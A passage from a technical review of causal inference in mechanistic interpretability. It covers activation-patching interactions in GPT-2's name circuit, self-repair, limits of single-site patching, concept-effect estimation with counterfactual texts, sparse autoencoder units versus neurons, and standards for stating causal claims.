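where δ_M and δ_B are the changes in the component and the bypass between the two inputs. H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, averaged over the states between the four runs. For example, take y = mb, whose mixed second derivative is 1. If m goes from 1 to 4 and b from 2 to 5, then INT is 3 × 3 = 9. The four outputs give the same answer: 20 − 8 − 5 + 2 = 9.

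Interactions should therefore be small when the two prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking GPT-2 small's attention heads by their noising effects and again by their denoising effects. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two lists have the same order:

| Task and corruption | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Verb agreement, with a singular subject made plural or the reverse | 0.996 |
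| Mary and John sentences, with the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias, with one gendered word changed | 0.603 |
| Completing a date range with a later year, with the first year changed | 0.513 |
| Mary and John sentences, with new names and no repetition | 0.509 |

The correlation fell to 0.15 on the last task in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 on the date task in GPT-2 XL. By contrast, 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from hand-written programs showed no measurable interaction. A patching method that works on these compiled models may still fail on trained ones.

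Using very similar prompts reduces the interaction but may hide part of the mechanism. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied a circuit with four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name. When they only swapped the names, none of these heads ranked among the top 26 under noising. Swapping the names still leaves one of them repeated, so it barely changes what these heads respond to. When they used new names with no repetition, one of the four heads ranked second.

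### Interactions in the GPT-2 name circuit

Wang and colleagues, who traced this circuit in 2023, assigned roles to 26 attention heads. Name mover heads copy the name that should come next. S-inhibition heads make the name movers pay less attention to the repeated name, and earlier heads detect the repetition. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interactions on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The unit is the logit, the raw score that a network gives to a token, and the outcome is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's:

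| Head (layer.head) | Role | Denoising effect (PIE) | Interaction (INT) | Noising effect (NIE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect in the network, yet corrupting it in a clean run reduces the network's preference for the correct name by only 0.294 logits. Restoring head 9.6 in a corrupted run increases that preference, but so does corrupting it in a clean run, so the sign of its effect depends on the test. Restoring head 5.5 alone has almost no effect, because it works through other heads that remain corrupted.

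Ranking attention heads by noising alone or denoising alone doesn't recover the whole circuit. Four backup heads that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising. All nine heads that detect the repetition rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them does by denoising.

Patching several components together adds interactions within every pair and every larger group, which comes to about 67 million terms for 26 heads. Corrupting the whole 26-head circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.08 once the circuit was corrupted. A single number for their contribution could not be correct in both conditions.

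A head's interaction with the rest of the network does not show which head backs it up. Three of the four backup heads that behave like name movers had nearly the same effect whether or not the name movers were intact. Head 10.2 has an interaction of only −0.07, but its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 after Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the name movers. They found partial redundancy on the date task too. Ablating one early feed-forward block lowered the outcome by 0.374 and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the two separate effects combined. This is weaker than the overdetermination in Mueller's example, because ablating either block alone has an effect.

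### Self-repair

When researchers damage one component of a network, later components often change in ways that offset part of the loss. This is called self-repair, and McGrath and colleagues named one form of it the Hydra effect in 2023. They tested their 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts about facts. When they replaced one attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the score of the top-ranked token. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower that score, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score.

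An earlier hypothesis was that networks learn to repair themselves because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because they found self-repair in a model trained without dropout.

During self-repair, the later layers compute the same functions as before, but on a different input. For example, a unit that always subtracts part of an earlier signal subtracts less when that signal is weaker. A single ablation cannot distinguish this response from a backup that switches on only after damage.

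Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, separated the two by varying the amount of damage. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect of a statement's truth on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to a dose λ, where 1 is the ordinary activation, −1 is the activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later unit r supported the original answer, and fitted a straight line:

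E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Suppose own_r is −0.5 and γ_r is −1. The unit's contribution is −1.5 in the ordinary run, −0.5 at dose 0 and 0.5 at dose −1. The unit's response to the damaged neurons has the same slope throughout, although the rise in its contribution looks like compensation for the damage.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between, explaining 65–91% of the variation depending on the model. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the same linear pattern, all with negative slopes. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these units, but it does not support the broader claim that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues chose the units in the four models because their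 weights favoured or suppressed words about truth, and tested those models on only one task, at one token. They also found that the response levels off beyond dose −1, and other smooth curves might fit the doses they tried.

The amount of repair also depends on the size of the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that retrieve the correct name in the Mary and John task and accounted for the result exactly:

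H = D − R − B − N

D is the removed heads' direct contribution, and H is the actual drop in the logit difference. R comes from copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the score of the name the model is about to predict but lower it less after the removal. B is the net change in all the other heads and feed-forward blocks, and N comes from the final rescaling of the activations.

They repeated the experiment in the Pythia models while holding some of the responding heads at their clean values:

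| Change in logits | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed (D) | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.888 | 0.851 |
| Drop with normal responses (H) | −0.067 | −0.226 | 0.476 | 0.581 |
| Drop with backup heads held | 0.078 | −0.125 | 1.316 | 0.878 |
| Drop with copy-suppression heads held too | 0.728 | 0.815 | 1.770 | 1.018 |

In the smallest model, removing heads that contributed almost 0.8 logits left the output slightly better than before. Someone running an ordinary ablation study would have concluded that the heads were useless. Most of their contribution became visible once Gupta and colleagues prevented both responses. In the largest model, about two thirds of the contribution was lost even when both responses were allowed. One reason is that its copy-suppression heads normally subtract only about 0.2 logits, compared with 1.1 in the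 smallest model, so reducing their suppression can make up for less of the loss.

The pattern also appeared when Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of these heads with only 4-bit precision instead of deleting the heads. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, though not steadily in between. All the prompts followed Mary and John templates, so the trend may not apply to other tasks. The amount of repair also varies between models of similar size. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model restored only about a third of the contribution, while McGrath and colleagues found 70% in a model close to that size.

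### States that single-site patching never reaches

Suppose head A feeds into head B, and a researcher has patched each separately. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows why these experiments may give no information about how B's effect would change if A changed.

Summarise the output of each head by one number, a and b, with clean values a₀ and b₀. In the simplest case the connection is affine, so that B computes b = ma + c from A. If the researcher patches A and lets B recompute, every state lies on the line b = ma + c. If the researcher patches B, every state lies on the line a = a₀. Now consider the term

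g = (a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

The second factor of g is zero on the first line and the first factor is zero on the second, so g is zero on both lines. Adding any multiple of g to a theory of how the output depends on a and b therefore doesn't change any of the theory's predictions for single-site patching.

For example, let a₀ = 1, m = 2 and c = 0, so b₀ = 2 and g = (a − 1)(b − 2a). Compare two theories:

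| Experiment | a | b | Theory 1: y = b | Theory 2: y = b + g/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Patch B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | 3 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Patch both | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The theories predict the same results in the first three rows and would do so for any other single-site experiment. But in Theory 1, raising b from 2 to 5 always adds 3 to the output, while in Theory 2 it adds 3 when A is clean and 6 when A is patched.

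A polynomial that is zero on both lines must be divisible by both factors of g, so every invisible polynomial is a multiple of g. Cubic polynomials in a and b have 10 independent coefficients. The invisible ones are combinations of g, ag and bg, so they make up 3 of the 10 dimensions, or 30%. With more heads, there is one line of states per head. On each line, a cubic reduces to a cubic in one variable, which has four coefficients. Because all the lines share the clean state, k heads give 3k + 1 constraints. With five heads, the cubics have 56 dimensions and the experiments give 16 constraints, so 40 dimensions, or 71.4%, remain invisible.

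These percentages apply only to affine connections. If the connection normalises its input as transformers do, the invisible polynomials start at degree 5. For the softmax function used in attention, Kadu and colleagues prove that there are none in their simplified two-site case.

Real connections do not follow exact lines, so Kadu and colleagues measured how visible g would be in practice. They analysed 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each run covered one pair of attention outputs and compared hundreds of single-site states with 256 joint states. Single-site patching could in principle detect every cubic, but the average squared size of g was more than ten times larger on the joint states in 171 of the 185 runs. In 180 runs, this ratio exceeded that of 95% of randomly chosen cubics.

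So a theory could be wrong about this interaction and still fit single-site data well, especially if the data are noisy. The result does not show that the networks contain the interaction. Kadu and colleagues chose the analysis after inspecting the data, excluded runs in which the output hardly varied, and reduced each attention output to one number. Many runs shared prompts and tasks, so 171 out of 185 does not estimate the rate for transformers in general.

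### The four-point test

To find out whether B's effect depends on A, a researcher can run the two missing experiments. Write Y(u, v) for the output when A is set to u and B to v. Kadu and colleagues calculate

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, b₀) − Y(a₀, v) + Y(a₀, b₀)

If T is zero, replacing b₀ with v has the same effect whether A is clean or set to u. In the example above, T is 5 − 2 − 5 + 2 = 0 under Theory 1 and 4 + 2 − 5 + 2 = 3 under Theory 2. The test works with the heads' full output vectors, so it does not require summarising each head by one number.

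They applied it to four S-inhibition heads and three name movers in GPT-2 small. In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head changed the name mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size (root mean square over 256 states), and the largest single deviation was 17.4%. For these heads, the effect measured on its own was usually a good guide to the effect after the upstream change.

Kadu and colleagues then fixed two size limits in advance and repeated the test on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. All eight templates met both limits. One limit was 1% of the range of the name mover's effect. In the first experiment, 1% of the range was about 6.5% of the typical effect, because the range included activations beyond those of the source prompts. They also planned a comparison with heads that play no known role in the circuit, but most of those interactions were too small to distinguish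 from rounding error. Their plan required every criterion to be met, so they still describe the overall result as exploratory.

The small value of T is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found in the same circuit, because the two experiments measured different things. Kadu and colleagues fixed the name mover's output, so they tested only how the rest of the network combines the two heads. They did not test whether the S-inhibition head changes what the name mover writes, which is thought to be the S-inhibition head's role. Vaidyanathan and colleagues let later heads recompute their outputs, and corrupting S-inhibition head 8.6 halved the harmful effect of negative name mover 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62. Changing an earlier head may therefore leave a later head's measured effect intact when the later head's output is fixed, but alter it when the later head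 can recompute.

Fitting a model to the single-site results cannot replace the missing runs. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic, and its median error in predicting T was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero.

### Effects that do not chain

Researchers often join local effects into a circuit, but A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C. Mueller illustrates this with another example from Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life. But the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive, because the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

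McGrath and colleagues describe a similar pattern in networks, which they call erasure. In their toy model, a component x feeds a later component f = −x, and the output is y = x + f. Changing x changes f, and changing f alone changes y. But changing x and letting f respond has no effect on y, because the direct effect of x on y and its effect through f cancel.

Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together guarantee that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. A must be able to produce every value of B, and every path from A to C must run through B. The whole residual stream can satisfy the second condition, but a single neuron or autoencoder unit rarely will, because skip connections and other units create paths around it. An arrow between two features in a circuit diagram is therefore evidence about those two features only, and the first feature's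 effect on the output needs a separate test.

The converse mistake is to discard every feature that has little effect on the output. Earlier researchers had studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. The circuit they found included an autoencoder unit in layer 3 that responded to sequences such as "1, 2, 3", but no units leading to it. Mueller repeated the search with that unit's activation, instead of the next token, as the outcome, and found units for particular numbers in the first layer, units for lists of numbers in the next, and units for increasing sequences in the one after that.

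The search also found units that respond to numbers in citations, which probably reflect the texts in the dataset more than a general ability to count. Including every local effect would make a circuit unreadable. Mueller recommends keeping some local effects and using more varied texts to filter out units that matter only for a particular format.

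## Does changing the feature show what the named concept does?

Someone who asks how sentiment affects a network's output may mean the sentiment of the text, the network's own representation of sentiment, or a direction that a researcher has labelled "sentiment". Experiments inside a network usually change the labelled direction. The result applies to the other two only if the label is right and the concept has no other way to affect the output.

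### Three changes and three effects

Suppose a network scores restaurant reviews. Let s be 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and let t be 1 for a review about food and −1 for one about service. A layer computes h₁ = s and h₂ = t, and the output is

y = h₁ + 3h₂ + s

where the last term arrives through a skip connection. In the researcher's data, every review about food is favourable and every review about service is unfavourable. The average activation is (1, 1) for favourable reviews and (−1, −1) for unfavourable ones, so the researcher labels the difference, (2, 2), "sentiment". The table starts from an unfavourable review about service:

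| Change | New (h₁, h₂) | y | Rise in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1) | −5 | 0 |
| Rewrite the text as a favourable review about service | (1, −1) | −1 | 4 |
| Set h₁ to 1 | (1, −1) | −3 | 2 |
| Add the labelled direction | (1, 1) | 3 | 8 |

Rewriting the text also changes what the skip connection carries, while setting h₁ does not. Adding the labelled direction changes the topic as well, and the topic accounts for 6 of the 8 points. This cannot be detected from the data, because they contain no favourable review about service.

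### Changing the concept in the input

The first question calls for changed inputs and an unaltered network. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the effect of a concept C on an image classifier f as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where I is the image and the averages run over the process that produces images. The effect depends on that process. Pasting a car into a photograph is a different intervention from changing whatever brings cars onto a street. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which fails for concepts that exclude each other.

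Goyal and colleagues demonstrated the measure on a network that told horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, and flipping a bar's colour did not change its output, so the true effect was zero. They compared this result with TCAV, which fits a direction to examples of a concept and measures how often a small step in that direction raises the network's score for a class. TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, the maximum, compared with 0 when the colours were balanced. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and orientation probably caused the error. The direction for colour may have captured orientation as well, much as the direction for sentiment captured topic.

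For real photographs, a generative model was trained to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept. Such a model can learn the same correlations, for example by adding cars whenever it draws bicycles.

Natural images alone cannot replace images in which the feature has been changed. In *From Black-box to Causal-box*, Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) describe two classifiers that judge whether a face is attractive. One responds to the smile, and the other to a hidden cause that the smile always matches. They agree on every photograph, but if the person had not smiled, the first would change its answer and the second would not. Hwang and colleagues prove that natural images can never answer such questions about classifiers that work directly from images. A classifier that works from labelled concepts avoids the problem if it uses only the concepts in question and others that they do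 not influence. For a question about smiling, the classifier could not use the height of the cheekbones, because smiling affects it.

To create changed inputs for language, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had people edit restaurant reviews in *CEBaB* (2022). Each edit changed one aspect of the meal: food, service, noise or ambiance. The collection grew from 2,299 OpenTable reviews to 15,089 texts, according to *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022). Five crowdworkers rated each text from one to five stars. The difference between a network's outputs on a review and on its edited version estimates how much that aspect affects the output for that review. An editor could also write the favourable review about service that the example lacks.

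Researchers then looked for cheaper substitutes. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) proposes using either edits by a language model or existing texts that match the original in other respects. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses edited questions to check language models' explanations of their own answers. It tests whether the explanations most often mention the concepts that change an answer most.

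### Texts from a known causal model

A human edit is a guess at how the text would have read if the concept had been different. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built causal models to replace human edits, each with at least eight concepts. The texts imitate job applicants' personal statements, medical forum posts and interviews with nurses about workplace violence.

GPT-4o writes each text from concept values drawn from the causal model and a randomly chosen persona and template, with its own randomness switched off. Changing a concept means keeping all the random draws, setting the concept to its new value, recomputing the concepts that depend on it, and having GPT-4o write the text again. This is Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals. It would fail if GPT-4o chose its words at random, because the two texts would then differ for reasons unrelated to the concept.

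In the job applications, gender influences an applicant's quality only through concepts such as education and work experience. Changing the gender can therefore change the education too, whereas editing "he" to "she" leaves the education the same. The first change measures the total effect of gender and the second measures a direct effect, so "changing the concept in the input" also needs a more exact description.

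Toker and colleagues produced 3,247 pairs of texts and tested how well eight explanation methods could estimate the effects of the changes on five networks without seeing the changed texts. A perfect method has an error of 0. The ordering score is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identifies which of two changes raises an answer's probability more. Guessing would give about 0.5.

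| Method | Error, all texts | Ordering, all texts | Error, medical posts | Ordering, medical posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by the activations of a network fine-tuned for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Matching by predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Erasing the concept from the activations | – | – | 0.65 | 0.46 |

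On the restaurant reviews, edits by a language model had done better than matching. Human edits were the standard of comparison there, and Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human editors. If so, the model's edits did better partly because they resembled the annotators' edits.

The pairs also show how strongly each network responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues conclude that language models without task-specific training respond weakly to race, gender and age, and they attribute this to training against bias. Their figures for GPT-4o only partly support this conclusion. In the job applications, changing the applicant's race shifted GPT-4o's predicted probabilities by a total of 0.417 on average, against a true effect of 0.636. In the interviews with nurses, changing race shifted the probabilities by 0.724, more than in any of the other four networks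 and well above the true effect of 0.484. These true effects come from the invented causal models and may differ for real nurses and applicants.

### Removing the concept inside the network

In amnesic probing, the researcher removes the information about a concept from the network's activations and measures how the output changes. In the review example, h₁ and h₂ both predict sentiment perfectly, so removing everything that predicts it sets both to 0. The score of the unfavourable review then rises by 4, from −5 to −1. Removing h₁ alone would raise it by 1, and rewriting the text as a neutral review about service would raise it by 2.

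The erasure method in the table is LEACE, which removes whatever a linear probe could use to detect the concept. Toker and colleagues applied it only to the medical posts, where removing a concept naturally corresponds to the absence of a symptom in the text. They also had to leave out GPT-4o because its activations are not public. LEACE was about as inaccurate as the language model's edits, and its ordering score was close to that of guessing.

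One possible reason for the low score is that erasure removes the information about whether the writer has a headache, while a post by someone without a headache can produce activations that indicate there is none. The score is therefore good evidence against using erasure to estimate the effect of a symptom in the text, but much weaker evidence against using it to measure how much the network relies on the removed information.

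### What causal representation learning can recover

The labelled direction failed in the example because sentiment and topic never varied separately. Causal representation learning studies which data are enough to recover such hidden variables. It usually assumes that hidden variables c produce the observations x through an unknown function g, so x = g(c).

Without further assumptions, the observations do not determine c. Suppose sentiment c₁ and topic c₂ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. Now define

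u₁ = (c₁ + c₂)/√2

u₂ = (c₁ − c₂)/√2

The variables u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same distribution. For any function that produces the texts from c₁ and c₂, another function produces the same texts from u₁ and u₂, so no one could tell from any amount of text which pair is the original. Joshi and colleagues cite general results of this kind from 1999 and 2019.

Interventions on the hidden variables can remove the ambiguity. *Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (Zhang, Li and Zheleva, 2025) applies an earlier proof to experiments that alter genes in cells. If each hidden variable is changed by at least one intervention, and the effects do not cancel in certain ways, then data from before and after the interventions determine the hidden causal graph up to a class of equivalent graphs. The researcher does not need to know in advance which variable each intervention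 changes. If no intervention changes some variable, the learned model may still predict well, but the data may not determine the full graph.

With language models, pairs of related texts are easier to collect. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the difference between a model's activations on two texts. The texts may differ in any number of concepts, and the researcher need not know which ones. Training favours coordinates in which each difference has few non-zero entries.

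In the review network, changing only the sentiment shifts the layer by (2, 0), and changing only the topic shifts it by (0, 2). Each shift has one non-zero entry in the coordinates h₁ and h₂, but would have two in coordinates along (1, 1) and (1, −1). For example, (2, 0) = (1, 1) + (1, −1). So if enough pairs change one concept at a time, sparsity favours h₁ and h₂.

The guarantee covers the concepts that vary between the paired texts, but only up to order and scale, so the researcher still has to find out which coordinate is sentiment and how large a step counts as one unit. The variation also has to be diverse enough. If every pair changes sentiment and topic together, all the shifts lie along (1, 1), and the autoencoder recovers the same mixture that the researcher labelled "sentiment" at the start.

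Even a perfectly recovered concept may have no effect. In the coin network, the activation h matched the coin on every run, but the output did not use it. Recovery therefore supports the label, but finding the effect still requires replacing the activation.

### Units that depend on the dictionary

Ordinary sparse autoencoders learn from single texts, so the guarantee for pairs does not cover their units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues reported that the units change with the dictionary size, which is the number of units in the autoencoder. They also trained a second autoencoder on the first one's units and could rebuild those units from a smaller set. In *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), Miller, Draye and Schölkopf add that autoencoders with different random starting points often learn substantially different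 units from the same data.

The size of the dictionary affects what an edit does. Suppose a small dictionary has one unit for Italian food, along (1, 0), while a larger one has a unit for pasta along (0.8, 0.6) and another for pizza along (0.8, −0.6). A review that mentions both pasta and pizza has the activation (1.6, 0). Zeroing the Italian food unit leaves (0, 0), but zeroing the pasta unit leaves (0.8, −0.6). To make the same edit with the larger dictionary, a researcher has to know that both units belong to the concept and zero them both.

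Labels do not solve the problem, because almost any set of directions can be given plausible labels. Joshi and colleagues point out that automatically written descriptions can score well even on random structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) discusses reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

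### Isolated edits

Miller and colleagues tried to make it easier to change one unit without affecting others. Raising a unit also changes the value along every direction that overlaps with its own, so they trained an autoencoder with a penalty on these overlaps, measured by the dot products between directions. For a simplified linear model, they proved an upper limit on the gap between an edit's intended and actual effects. This limit falls as the average squared overlap falls.

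The overlaps cannot all be zero, because the autoencoder has 65,536 units and the residual stream of the language model, Gemma 2 2B, has only 2,304 dimensions. A standard bound implies that when one unit changes, the squared changes along the others add up, on average, to at least 27 times its own squared change. But these changes are spread over 65,535 units, and the autoencoder keeps only the 20 highest values, so most of the changes may not affect those 20.

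After training the autoencoder, Miller and colleagues inserted it halfway through the model and trained the model to work with it on maths problems. They took 12 units that they interpreted as men's first names. Whenever the unit for the name in a problem became active, they switched it off and added another name's direction. Across 3,960 combinations, the new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers with the strongest penalty and in 62.2% without one, while accuracy on the problems was about the same.

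The evidence that the rest of the text stayed the same is weaker. The share of the original wording that survived in order was 0.763 without a penalty and 0.773 with the strongest one, but it fell to 0.746 and 0.730 with the two milder ones. Accuracy is also easy to preserve here, because the name in a problem doesn't affect the answer, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge. And since they retrained the language model around the new units, the experiment shows that a network can be adapted to allow cleaner edits, but not that the original network represented its concepts separately.

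A unit's label can mislead, as an edit by Miller and colleagues shows. They replaced the unit for "Mike" with one whose automatic description was about aquarium capacity and fish populations. The model then solved a problem about someone called Aquaman. The description was based on the texts that activate the unit, and it poorly predicted what the unit would do in place of a name.

### Do single neurons have one job?

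Learned dictionaries became popular because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Several studies from 2026 dispute that view of neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. About 90% of these cases had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata cautions that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job. A neuron's job can also broaden in ways that a short name would miss. One neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

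Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They read the contributions with the J-lens, which turns activations into words. The J-lens averages the network's local slopes over many token positions, some of which add a lot of noise (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*), so the 1% figure depends partly on the quality of the lens.

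Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a network's computation as sparsely as autoencoder units do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each run, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. They found that most neurons have a single or dominant role, but acknowledge that some have several unrelated ones.

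If these findings hold up, they remove one source of ambiguity. A neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. The neuron does not depend on the size or random starting point of a dictionary, so two researchers who set the same neuron to the same value at the same token make the same edit. Editing neurons also avoids the problem that many activation vectors can share one feature value, and it involves no flexible search that could produce a parasite feature.

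The findings do not establish that a neuron's function matches the concept someone has in mind. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" when its activation is negative. It does this on two unrelated kinds of prompt, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John". Making the activation more negative would test the effect of promoting that name, but would reveal little about the network's knowledge of either subject. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers. A neuron can therefore be good for controlling an output without being an equally good measure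 of the concept in the text.

A concept may also involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong, though the neurons generally represented related concepts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number grew about twentyfold. These results show that a model can have clean units and still use a great many of them at once. They don't show how many neurons one concept needs, because the counts cover everything a model does at a token.

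In the review network, h₁ encodes sentiment perfectly and carries no information about topic. Setting h₁ still has only half the effect of rewriting the review, because the other half goes through the skip connection. A researcher can discover this by running the network on the rewritten review and copying h₁ from that run into the run on the original. Copying h₁ raises the score by 2, whereas rewriting the text raises it by 4.

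## What must a study state and check before it claims a cause?

The rises of 4 and 2 in the review network are both correct, but if a paper reported either one as "the effect of sentiment", readers would not know which effect it was. Several groups have proposed standards for wording and checking such claims. Other researchers doubt that strict standards help much, and would judge a method by whether it solves a practical problem.

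### Estimand, interventions and remaining explanations

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify the estimand, the class of interventions the claim covers, and the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations they cannot distinguish with their evidence. They give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but they respond differently to a magnet. The explanations that remain open for a network likewise depend on which interventions the researcher has tried.

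Suppose a researcher studies the review network using only reviews about service, for which h₂ is −1. The estimand is the average change in the output when h₁ goes from −1 to 1 on such reviews, and the interventions copy h₁ from favourable reviews into unfavourable ones. Two equations fit everything the researcher sees:

y = h₁ + 3h₂ + s

y = −h₁h₂ + 3h₂ + s

When h₂ is −1, as it is for reviews about service, both equations reduce to h₁ − 3 + s and give a rise of 2. When h₂ is 1, as it is for reviews about food, the first equation still gives a rise of 2, but the second gives a fall of 2. The experiment therefore identifies the effect on reviews about service but not on reviews about food.

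Joshi and colleagues describe two ways a claim can go beyond its evidence. The evidence may come from a lower level of Pearl's ladder than the claim, as when a successful probe is the only support for "the network uses this feature". Or it may come from the right level but fit several explanations, as in the example.

A study's purpose determines how far its evidence must narrow the possible explanations. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a researcher who only wants to sort texts into two groups can tolerate any invertible linear remixing of the coordinates, because a linear classifier can undo it. They suggest that steering requires identifying the right subspace for a concept, but not the right axes within it, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual coordinates. They offer these requirements as starting points for research, and nobody has yet worked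 out the weakest requirement that is enough for reliable steering or editing.

### What ablations, autoencoders and steering support

Joshi and colleagues apply the framework to several common methods:

| Evidence | Claim it often accompanies | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating a circuit changes the behaviour | This circuit is the mechanism | This ablation changes the behaviour on the tested prompts |
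| A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations well | Its units are the network's concepts | The units are one sparse description of the activations |
| A unit's automatic label predicts when it activates | The unit represents the labelled concept | The label separates texts that activate the unit from texts that do not |
| Adding a vector makes refusals more common | The network has a refusal variable | The vector gives some control over refusal |

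In the first row, Joshi and colleagues stress the difference between sufficiency and necessity. They hold that necessity is a counterfactual claim about a particular input, and that average effects do not establish it. Rerunning that input with the circuit ablated does establish it. It is harder to justify calling it "the" circuit, because other circuits may produce the same behaviour, as they did in the small XOR networks. A researcher who claims uniqueness therefore has to say which alternatives were searched and ruled out.

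The autoencoder can reconstruct its input equally well with many different sets of units, because the encoder can apply any invertible function to the units as long as the decoder undoes it before decoding. The sparsity penalty rules out many of these alternatives, but several sparse dictionaries can still reach similar scores.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. This figure depends on how one reads ordinary verbs. They assigned "encodes" to the counterfactual level, for example, but many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can recover the information. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that half of the findings are unreliable.

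### Do papers state their assumptions?

In the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examine whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. They list three assumptions for activation patching: the chosen components account for every causal path, the patch does not activate a dormant circuit, and the score captures the behaviour of interest. A large patching effect does not test the second assumption, because activating a dormant circuit would also produce a large effect. Lin and Liu use the term "validation metric substitution" for presenting such a score as causal evidence without stating the assumptions needed to justify it.

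They audited ten well-known papers on circuits, patching, autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing:

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
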